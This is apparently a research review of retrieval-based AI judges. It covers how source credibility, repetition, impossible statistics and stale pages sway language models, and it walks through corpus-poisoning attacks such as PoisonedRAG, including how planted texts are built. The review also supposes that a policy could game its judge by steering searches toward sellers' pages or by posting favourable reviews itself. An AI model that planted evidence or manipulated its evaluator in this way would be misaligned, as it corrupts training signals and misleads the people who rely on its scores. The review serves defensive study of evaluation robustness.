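# Source Credibility and Planted Documents in Retrieval for AI Judges

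## What is an AI judge that searches for evidence, and where can bad documents enter?

An AI judge is a language model that scores a claim, an answer or the outcome of an action. Developers use AI judges because people are slow and expensive at the same work. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. Some judges rely only on what the model learned in training. A retrieval-based judge first searches a corpus, which may be a closed collection such as Wikipedia or the whole indexed web, and bases its verdict on the documents it finds. The quality of the verdict is therefore limited by the quality of those documents and by how the judge weighs them.

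Suppose someone with a sore knee asks an AI adviser what to take, and the adviser recommends a herbal extract as a food supplement. It says the extract eases knee pain, does not harm the liver, is safe to take with common painkillers, and comes in capsules. A judge then has to score this advice. It can check the four claims the same day by searching for trials and safety reports. It can also act as an outcome judge by waiting some months and searching for what happened to people who took the extract. The adviser is the policy, the model that developers train or select using the judge's scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, have already used a web-searching judge to supply part of a model's reward.

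### Why a judge needs to search

A language model doesn't know about developments after its training data end, and it knows little about obscure subjects even before then. A new herbal extract is both recent and obscure. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to accept the claim. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT grade biographies in which human checkers had found 42.5% of the facts supported. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% from memory and 47.6% when it was given retrieved Wikipedia passages.

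Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still lean towards accepting claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models as judges without search on two collections of labelled claims, VeriFastScore and FaStFact-Bench. The strongest overall, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in VeriFastScore and 42% of those in FaStFact-Bench. Some of these claims may well be true, since "unsupported" also covers claims that the evidence merely fails to confirm. Adding a search engine does not solve the problem by itself. GPT-4.1 accepted 74% of the unsupported claims in VeriFastScore from memory and 64% when it ran inside SAFE, a search pipeline from 2024. On FaStFact-Bench, its acceptance rate rose from 61% from memory to 66% with SAFE.

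Also, nobody can look up on the day of the advice whether the extract will help this knee or hurt this liver. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* what can go wrong when feedback comes too early. They trained shopping chatbots on the ratings of simulated customers. When the customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but their real utility, which depended on whether the product met their need and at what price, fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. When the customers saw how the purchase turned out before giving their rating, utility rose.

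Liang and colleagues simulated those outcomes with another language model, but a judge of real advice has to look them up. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that does this for news events. In autumn 2025, its agents wrote 1,499 questions about the following months. In January 2026, three web-searching agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, handled the 131 questions where the three disagreed. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. That is a good result, but the agents searched the ordinary web, not one that somebody had tampered with. The Gemini agents also tended to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

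### How an answer becomes a score

Most designs follow similar steps. The judge splits the answer into claims small enough to check one at a time; the advice about the extract yields four. For each claim, it writes a search query or uses the claim itself. A retriever, the component that ranks documents by how well they match the query, returns the top few documents, often three to ten. The judge then compares the claim with the retrieved text, assigns a label such as "supported" or "unsupported", and combines the labels for all the claims into a score.

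Retrievers match documents to queries by words, by meaning, or by both. Word-matching methods, such as the standard BM25, favour documents that share words with the query, especially rare words. Embedding methods turn the query and every document into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers or more, placing texts with similar meanings close together. They then return the documents nearest to the query. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. Word matching has trouble finding a passage about the "villain Sauron", but embeddings can connect the two. On real Google queries, the paper's embedding retriever placed a passage with the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based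 Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for vectors of a given length, a large enough collection contains sets of documents that no query can return together as its top results. The most important limit for a judge is that both word matching and embeddings measure how well a document matches the query, and a false document can match it perfectly.

The simplest score is the share of claims that pass. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, Min and colleagues define it as

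$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the claim and as 0 if it does not. If the judge finds support for everything except the claim about the liver, the adviser scores 3/4. Note that every claim has equal weight, so the capsules count for as much as the liver.

An answer that states only one safe fact would get a perfect score under this formula. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore combines precision $P$, the share of claims that are supported, with recall $R$, the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$ and capped at 1. $K$ is the median number of claims that models make on that kind of task, and the score is $2PR/(P+R)$. With $K = 6$, the adviser's answer, which has three supported claims out of four, scores 0.6. A single bad document that changed the liver claim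 from unsupported to supported would raise the score to 0.8.

### From FActScore to EAVer

FActScore (May 2023) set the pattern for current judges. It checks biographies against English Wikipedia, and its definition explicitly assumes that pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it comes reasonably close to meeting this assumption, and they warn against using the method with sources whose texts often contradict each other.

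The web is such a source, and the next judges searched it. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with live Google results. *HalluLens* (2025) explains the choice as a balance of accuracy, accessibility and timeliness. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a language model writes targeted queries for each claim, reasons over the results in several steps and labels the claim supported, irrelevant or unsupported. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim.

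VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that could in principle be verified, uses each claim as its own Google query, and takes in the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. A claim passes only if the results support every part of it and none contradicts any part. Everything else goes into one "unsupported" category, which seemed harmless because outright conflict was rare in ordinary search results. Song and colleagues report that human annotators checked 320 claims and found 9 that the results contradicted and 7 for which the results pointed both ways. Under the same rule, a single planted page that contradicts a true claim is enough to make it fail, whereas a planted page that supports a false claim can make it pass only if no other result contradicts it. The model may not apply the rule this strictly in practice.

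EAVer, from 2026, is a later design in which a single small model runs the whole check and decides when to search. It lists the claims, rates its confidence in each, and groups claims about the same person or thing. If it is confident about a whole group, it labels the claims from memory. Otherwise it runs one search for the group, compresses the results into a one-line memo, and labels every claim in the group using the memo. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this on 1,447 worked examples. It needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with about 16 for the earlier judge that searched least and 107 for SAFE. It accepts 42% of unsupported claims on VeriFastScore and 36% on FaStFact-Bench. Before training and without search, the same model accepted nearly 90% on both.

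This saving carries a risk when documents are bad. All four claims about the extract concern the same thing, so EAVer might settle them with one search, and one misleading page could then affect all four verdicts through the memo. A confident judge does not search at all, so nothing corrects it if the facts have changed since its training. In its designers' tests, EAVer's high-confidence verdicts were wrong 15% of the time. Zheng and colleagues did not test it against planted pages.

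### Four kinds of bad evidence

The documents that mislead a judge differ in who made them and why, and so in where they get into the pipeline.

| Kind of evidence | Supplement example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but poor | A blogger sincerely credits the extract for a knee that would have healed anyway | In the corpus; it reaches the judge if it matches the query |
| Outdated | A safety review predates the first reports of liver damage | In the corpus, or in the judge's own memory when it skips the search; it does its harm at the comparison, if the judge overlooks the date |
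| Planted by an outsider | The manufacturer publishes a summary of a trial that never took place | In the corpus, before the judge searches |
| Produced or chosen by the policy | The adviser words its claims so that the search returns sellers' pages, or posts favourable reviews itself | In the claims and queries, or in the corpus |

Even well-kept collections contain poor evidence that nobody planted. Min and colleagues checked 30 supposed errors by hand and traced one to Wikipedia itself, which listed a single award for a film director in a table but "various" awards in the text, citing a news article that did not support the claim. The proportion is presumably much higher on the open web. Some designers now give the judge written guidance on source reliability. The fact-checking agent in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), for example, uses a four-tier hierarchy.

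A reliable page can also be too old. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, give the example of a question about what is new in the iPhone 17 Pro's camera. A collection that ends before the phone's release will still return pages that look relevant. Their system, which builds a judge's scoring criteria from retrieved passages, uses a language model to compare each passage with the time the question implies and discards the mismatches. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, filter by date for a different purpose. They drop every page that is newer than the claim or has no clear date, so that the fact-checker uses only what was available when the claim appeared. This filter does not address stale pages, and an outcome judge could not use it unchanged because the pages it needs are newer than the claim.

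An outsider who plants a document has a stake in the verdict but had no part in writing the answer being judged. The outsider could be the extract's manufacturer, or a competitor who wants the extract to look dangerous. They must guess what the judge will search for and write a document that matches the query and convinces the judge.

The policy has less to guess about what the judge will search for, because the judge takes its claims, and often its queries, from the policy's own words. An adviser that uses the extract's brand name instead of its botanical name may pull the search towards shops and away from medical journals, even though every page the judge then finds is real. This can happen without anyone intending it, since training will make answers with the brand name more common if they score better. The policy could go further and write documents that the judge later finds, which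 would damage outcome judges in particular. Liang and colleagues argue for waiting until the outcome is in, but their argument assumes that the AI's output has no influence on what the evaluator later learns about that outcome. An adviser that can post reviews of the extract it recommended does have that influence.

### Planted evidence and prompt injection

A retrieved page can also contain instructions for the judge to score in a certain way, whatever the evidence. This attack is called prompt injection. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. Cisco explains that in the direct form the attacker gives the model the input, while in the indirect form the input arrives through a third-party channel. Instructions in a web page that a judge retrieves are therefore indirect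 prompt injection.

Planted evidence persuades through false content, such as the report of the trial that never took place, rather than through instructions. A judge that counts this report in the extract's favour is working as designed. Planted evidence and indirect injection therefore need different defences. Cisco lists input filtering and a moderating language model among the measures against indirect injection. Both can look for text that tries to direct the judge, but the false trial report contains no such text. If a page contains both instructions and the false report, a filter that removes the instructions still leaves the report in place.

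## How do language models weigh sources that disagree, are poor or are out of date?

A judge that retrieves a false trial report still has to weigh it against the other documents the search returned. A careful person would ask who wrote each document, how the writer could know, and when they wrote it. Language models respond to these cues to some extent, but also to things that have little to do with truth, such as how often the same text appears.

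Most of this research tests question answering. Researchers give a model conflicting documents and ask it a question, whereas an AI judge is given a claim to score. Only one of the main studies asks the model for a verdict on claims, and those claims are political.

### Relevance before credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models of the time, such as LLaMA-2 Chat and GPT-4, weigh conflicting sources. They collected controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages on both sides. The model read one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and was told to use only those texts. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which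 the model's answer agreed with it.

The paragraph's similarity to the question mattered most. In four of the five models, all but GPT-4, paragraphs with embeddings closer to the question's won clearly more often. The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate. Adding one line at the top to state that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

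This is a problem for a retrieval-based judge, because the retriever has already picked the documents for their match to the query. A page written to match the claim could rank higher in the search and then also have more influence on the verdict. However, Wan and colleagues did not give the models web addresses or publication dates, so the models often could not tell who had written a page.

### Institutions against individuals

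In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information along with its sources. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. To keep out anything the models had learned in training, the researchers invented both the facts and the sources. From 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, they built 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in a single value, such as a date of birth. The sources were made-up government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users.

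The model had to choose between the two values, first without any sources and then with a source attached to each table. The source preference is the resulting change in the probability of the first table's answer:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the pair of tables without sources and $C'$ is the same pair with them. Suppose a model gives table A's date of birth a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62% once a government registry stands behind table A and a social media user behind table B, the source preference is +12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over all pairs, and showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

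All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

This ranking is a reasonable default, but none of these agencies and newspapers existed. A name that sounded like a newspaper was enough to influence the models, and an outsider who plants a page can choose such a name too.

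The models also rarely declined to answer, although they had no firm basis for choosing between two equally plausible values from unknown sources. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without sources. The most cautious model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them. A judge can decline by reporting that the evidence conflicts, but most of these models would probably accept one source's claim instead.

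### Repetition can outweigh credibility

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government, the strongest kind of source, against a majority from social media, the weakest kind. They presented the social media side in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
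| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, but they kept the government's answer when the table appeared once under two names. So the models responded mainly to the repeated text and very little to a second supporter. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, which leads them to rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it before.

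A judge should instead count independent sources and ignore copies. The extract's manufacturer might issue one press release that eight online shops paste into their product pages. A judge that reads the top ten results could then see the same sentence eight times and a regulator's safety notice only once, even if nobody has broken into any system.

Asking the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, froze one copy as a teacher $f_t$, and trained a second copy $f_s$ to minimise

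$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(R)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a prompt that shows each table once, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the trained copy close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The second trains it to answer $R$ as the teacher answers $U$.

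The training used newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, when the model chose between a government table and one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table in that case. When the other table came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

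This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model that read tidy tables and picked an answer without reasoning. The researchers point out that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in that setting. Removing duplicates is harder on the web because copies come with small changes, and a filter that removes everything similar may also remove real confirmation from a second source.

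### Statistics that cannot be true

A planted trial report would carry a respectable name, describe a method and give numbers. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check such numbers when they combine several sources. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party estimated the same quantity, which concerned customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease. Each model then gave its own estimate.

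The Source Preference Index measures how far that estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $a$ stands for the analyst's figure, $c$ for the average of what the other sources report, and $\hat{y}$ for the number the model settles on. An index of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In the retention case, the analyst reports 49% while the others report 85%, 82% and 80%, a mean of 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on about 52–55% in one trial. Taking 55% gives

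$$SPI = \frac{55 - 82.3}{49 - 82.3} \approx 0.82$$

so a single dissenter had far outweighed three other sources. What makes this worse is that the analyst's statistics were impossible. The analyst claimed a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 accounts, which would take a sample in the millions. Sonnet's reasoning even called the interval suspicious, and then gave the analyst heavy weight anyway.

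The way the analyst presented the claim made a large difference. A bare number had little effect. A description of a suitable method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's claim, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra effect of valid ones. Technical jargon that did not fit the task had almost no effect. The models seem to recognise what a suitable method looks like without checking whether it could have produced the results.

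Models can check a claim's statistics, at least in easy cases. When a model saw the retention claim alone and had to review its statistics, it identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But all six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so this review isn't a usable detector as it stands. In the advertising case, the p-value was too small for the experiment's design, and the best model found this flaw only 23% of the time.

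Giving the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics on some of them, but usually reduced the influence of valid statistics as well. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, though the term seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4, whose index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. With Qwen 32B, the checklist increased the influence of both. An AI judge in actual use would not have a checklist written by the people who planted the errors.

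The experiment also varied whether the senior colleague was a superior or a peer, and whether the other sources disclosed a conflict of interest. In one version, the analyst mentions having built the model while bringing the company in as a possible investment. The study averages each source's share of influence over both variations, so its figures do not show how much rank or disclosure mattered. A methods description still had more influence than authority. In the retention case, the analyst's share rose from 17–29% with a bare claim to 44–72% with a valid method and statistics, and the senior colleague and the two other sources split the rest.

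### Recognising the better source and following it

A model might give an unreliable source too much weight because it fails to detect the unreliability, or because it detects it but doesn't adjust for it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separate these two failures. They gave 13 models 500 written scenarios in which reports conflict. In the central test, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would choose. They then swapped the two records to see whether the choice changed.

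When there are two possible answers and both are equally likely at the start, a source that is right half the time adds no information. The better source's answer therefore has a 7/8 chance of being correct, so a judge that must choose should always follow it. Swapping the two sources' records should then shift the judge's choices by 100 percentage points.

| Model | Names the better source (%) | Swapping track records (points) | Changing event time (points) | Changing text order (points) |
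|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

All seven of these models could almost always say which source had the better record, but their choices ranged from following that source completely to ignoring it. So a developer who asks a judge which source is more reliable and gets good answers has learned little about how the judge will score. When researchers in the Schuster study asked models directly which source was more credible, the stated preference also significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

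Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models take into account that two reports share an origin. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 2.0 points when a report was repeated, by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same observation, and by 58.7 points when the second speaker brought a separate observation, which is roughly the desired pattern. GPT-5.4 also responded strongly to separate observations, with a shift of 75.0 points. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model on track records, was inconsistent here. It shifted by 42.3 points in this test but by only 0.7 in another that varied independence along with track record and evidence quality.

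Repetition mattered little here, although it overturned the ranking of sources in the Schuster experiments. The models differ, but the more important reason may be that these scenarios state where each report came from. A shop that pastes in a press release often doesn't say so, and a judge would first have to work out that the eight pages about the extract go back to one document. This benchmark does not test that step with real pages.

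Changing the prompt can change how some models weigh sources. Restating the facts about each source alongside the original scenario raised the effect of track records in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source and adding a written rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points. Track records had little effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B under any of these prompts.

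### Poor evidence about health

The studies so far used invented facts or staged conversations, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 49 real health questions. Of these, 22 were about COVID-19 and 27 were about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had labelled web documents on each question as helpful or harmful, based largely on whether the documents agreed with the medical consensus. The study added documents that a language model had written to mislead. The most effective kind was written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer, rather than adapted from an existing page.

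The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 27 general health questions, with neutral wording and a single document.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful, written by people | Written by a model to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

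One bad page was enough to turn mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, and GPT-5 was hardly safer than a small open model. The models did better on COVID-19, where GPT-5 answered 80.2% of questions correctly after reading a harmful page and 31.1% after reading the most misleading kind. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models more thoroughly against pandemic misinformation. Models would not have had that extra training for a new herbal extract.

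Models answer more accurately when they see helpful documents alongside misleading ones, but the gain depends on the mixture. The researchers tested mixtures only with GPT-4.1. On general health questions worded to lean towards the truth, its accuracy with the most misleading kind of document was 1.7%. Adding one helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. Accuracy was close to 100% with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, and about 4% with two helpful and eight misleading. The larger group always came first in these sets of ten, so position may have contributed, although it made little difference in the pairs. The percentages are based on a few dozen questions at most.

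Misleading context can sway a judge even when it already knows the answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In a separate test with a single misleading input, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for facts whose surrounding facts the model also knew well, and by 28.8 points for more isolated facts. A model's knowledge about an obscure supplement is likely to be isolated in this way.

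### Poor evidence about politics

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, come closest to testing an AI judge. Their benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each with a true or false verdict derived from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Its corpus is 16,331 Reddit documents. These are ordinary political argument, with its usual omissions and slanted framing, rather than posts planted to deceive a model.

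All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, even though the prompts warned that the context might be irrelevant or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score from memory, 74.5%, which fell to 70.1% with one retrieved document and 68.6% with five. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70.0% to 66.9% and then to 57.8%. The reasoning model o4-mini lost less than a percentage point with one document, though it started lower, at 63.7%. The search returned at least one misleading document for 21.3% of the claims when it fetched one result, and for 44.8% when it fetched five.

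When the models saw only misleading documents, they all scored below 50%, worse than chance. Zeng and colleagues classed a document as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so this test used only documents already known to mislead a language model. The drop under ordinary retrieval does not have this selection problem. In a small comparison with 64 examples and four people, the two non-experts did better when they had the documents, and the two experts did about as well with them as without them.

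This result seems to contradict Min and colleagues' finding on biographies, where retrieved Wikipedia passages brought ChatGPT's estimate much closer to the human one. The corpus explains the difference, because retrieval helps when the documents contain information the model lacks, and Reddit posts alone often don't. The models may also have seen some of PolitiFact's verdicts in training, which would inflate their scores when they answer from memory. A judge that searched the whole web would find better pages than these posts, but also many more like them.

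### From answering questions to judging claims

All these experiments test how a model reads conflicting texts and settles on one version, and a judge does the same when its sources disagree. There is no obvious reason why a preference for repeated text or impressive statistics would disappear when the output is a score. The exact percentages may differ for judges, though. The Schuster experiments, for example, did not allow step-by-step reasoning, and a judge that reasons at length may do better or worse.

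The result could be different for a judge, because a judge starts from a claim that takes a side. When GPT-4.1 read a harmful page on general health, it was right 50.9% of the time if the question leaned towards the truth and 32.6% if it leaned away, for example by citing a doctor's support for a treatment that does not work. A false claim from the adviser also leans away from the truth.

The second is that many judges can label a claim "unsupported", and a strict rule like VeriScore's requires that label whenever the search results conflict. Zeng and colleagues allowed only true or false, so their accuracy figures do not show how often a judge would use a third label.

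### Outdated evidence

An old page can mislead without containing an error. Wan and colleagues give the example of whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction. One page describes the population's collapse and another its recovery, and each may have been right at the time. In one RAGuard example, the claim is about 2010 and the Reddit post is about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model treated the post as a contradiction and changed a correct verdict, although people could see that the two statements were about different years.

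The event-time test by Zhang and colleagues measures this ability with scenarios about things that can change, such as where an item is or which version is current. The researchers independently varied when a reported event took place and where the report appeared in the text. A good judge should respond to the time of the event and ignore the position of the report, since a search engine can list an old page above a new one.

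GPT-6 Sol did almost exactly that, shifting 99.8 points for event time and 0.2 for text order. Qwen3.5-27B shifted 52.3 points for event time and 43.7 for text order, so the order of the search results could affect its answers nearly as much as the order of events. Claude Opus 4.7 was mostly unaffected by text order but shifted only 25.3 points for event time. The newest model in the group also did best, which suggests that the weakness can be fixed.

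The test is easier than the real task in one respect, because the scenarios give the times. A web page about the extract may have no date, or may show today's date above text from three years ago. A judge also has to realise that a newer page might exist when the search returns only old ones, and GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score doesn't measure that ability.

### Why outcome judges are especially exposed

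An outcome judge's verdict depends on the day it searches because relevant evidence is still appearing, whereas most of the documents relevant to a historical fact already exist.

Early reports may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a small trial finds that the extract eases knee pain, and a larger trial a year later finds no benefit. A judge that searches between the two trials sees only the first result and rewards the adviser. By the time of the second trial, news sites and shops have had a year to copy the first result, while the correction may exist on a single page. A judge that searches then and favours repeated text can accept the old result even though the newer and better evidence is in its search results.

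Models did better when Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the final state to their scenarios. With that record, 11 of the 13 models gave the right answer at least 96% of the time, including several that had ignored track records completely. Waiting for such a record is therefore a good policy when one will eventually exist, but for many kinds of advice none ever will.

Silence is even harder to interpret than an early report. If the judge finds no reports of liver damage, the extract may be safe, or it may be too soon for anyone to have noticed and published the harm. Some invented numbers show how much the timing matters. Say there is a 20% chance that the extract damages the liver. If it does, there is a 10% chance that reports will be online after three months and an 80% chance after two years. If it doesn't, assume that no such reports appear. After three months of silence,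 the probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

which is almost where it started. After two years of silence, the same calculation gives about 5%. A judge that reads "no reports found" as "no harm" would give the adviser the same score on both dates, although the first search had revealed next to nothing.

If such a judge were used in training, it would favour advice whose harms appear late over advice whose harms appear early, even if the late harms were worse. This would happen even if no one planted a document. The judge could avoid part of the problem by answering "too early to tell", but the low abstention rates in the Schuster experiments suggest that many models would rarely do so unless developers trained or instructed them to.

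## How does a planted document get retrieved and believed?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which bad documents the model would read. A real attacker has to get bad documents to the model through the search. In corpus poisoning, the attacker plants documents in the corpus and relies on the retriever to return them. Most research on it concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from documents that a retriever finds. A retrieval-based judge has the same structure, with a claim in place of the question and a verdict in place of the answer.

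### Two conditions and a text in two parts

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed the attack against which later work usually measures itself. The attacker picks a question $Q$ and a wrong answer $R$, then writes a text $P$ and adds it to the corpus $D$. If $E(Q; D \cup \{P\})$ stands for the few texts that the retriever returns, $P$ has to meet two conditions:

$$P \in E(Q; D \cup \{P\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R$$

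A planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top results for the question. The persuasion condition, which Zou and colleagues call the generation condition, is that a model that reads only this text gives the wrong answer. This condition is defined for the text alone because the attacker can't see what else the retriever will return. A text that convinces a model on its own will probably still have some influence when the model reads it alongside others.

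The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is the closest match to it, but does little to persuade the model of the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the retriever returned every planted copy of the bare question, but the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions that got the attacker's answer) was only 3%. When the planted passages were persuasive but didn't include the question, the retriever returned only 48% of them, and the attack success rate was 69%.

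Zou and colleagues therefore join two parts to make each planted text, $P = S \oplus I$. The first part, $S$, is meant to get the text retrieved, and $I$ is a short false passage that a language model writes to support the wrong answer. When the texts had both parts, the retriever returned 96% of them and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

If the attacker doesn't know the retriever, $S$ is simply the question. If the attacker has the retriever's parameters, as with a publicly available one, they can start from the question and swap words to bring the text's vector as close as possible to the question's:

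$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ turn the question and the text into vectors, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close the vectors are. This extra knowledge helped little. It usually got slightly more planted texts retrieved, but the swapped words can make the text's meaning less clear, and the plain question already worked very well.

An attack on a judge may not need both parts. Many judges search with the claim itself, and a page that says the extract does not harm the liver both matches that search and supports the claim. Something similar happened on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. There, the false passages alone met both conditions, since the retriever returned 99% of them and the attack always succeeded.

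### Five texts among millions

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three collections. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer for each question, and the attacker planted five texts for each one. The retriever returned five texts, and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

| Question set | Clean texts in corpus | Success, retriever unknown (%) | Success, retriever known (%) | Retriever unknown, question reworded (%) |
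|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97 | 97 | 87 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99 | 94 | 93 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91 | 90 | 79 |

When the attacker did not know the retriever, attacks succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across the three collections and eight language models. An attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, which can slightly overstate the success rate. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the rate was 97% by this automatic measure and 92% when checked by hand.

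Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on fact-checking, which is close to what an AI judge does. They took 100 claims from the FEVER dataset and had the model decide whether the retrieved texts supported each claim, refuted it or did not settle it. The attack produced the intended wrong verdict in 97% of cases when the attacker did not know the retriever and 88% when the attacker did. So the attack also works outside question answering, at least against a simple judge that searches once per claim.

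Five texts among 2.7 million is a poison rate (planted documents as a percentage of clean ones) of about 0.0002%. That is enough because the model reads only five texts, and often few clean texts match the question well enough to compete with the planted ones for those places. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that for most of 50 Natural Questions queries, fewer than three of the top five texts were relevant. A planted text that opens with the exact question easily outranks the irrelevant ones.

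In the main experiment on Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved texts were planted, so the model received almost nothing that contradicted them. Making the corpus larger doesn't help if the added documents are about other subjects. The attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages.

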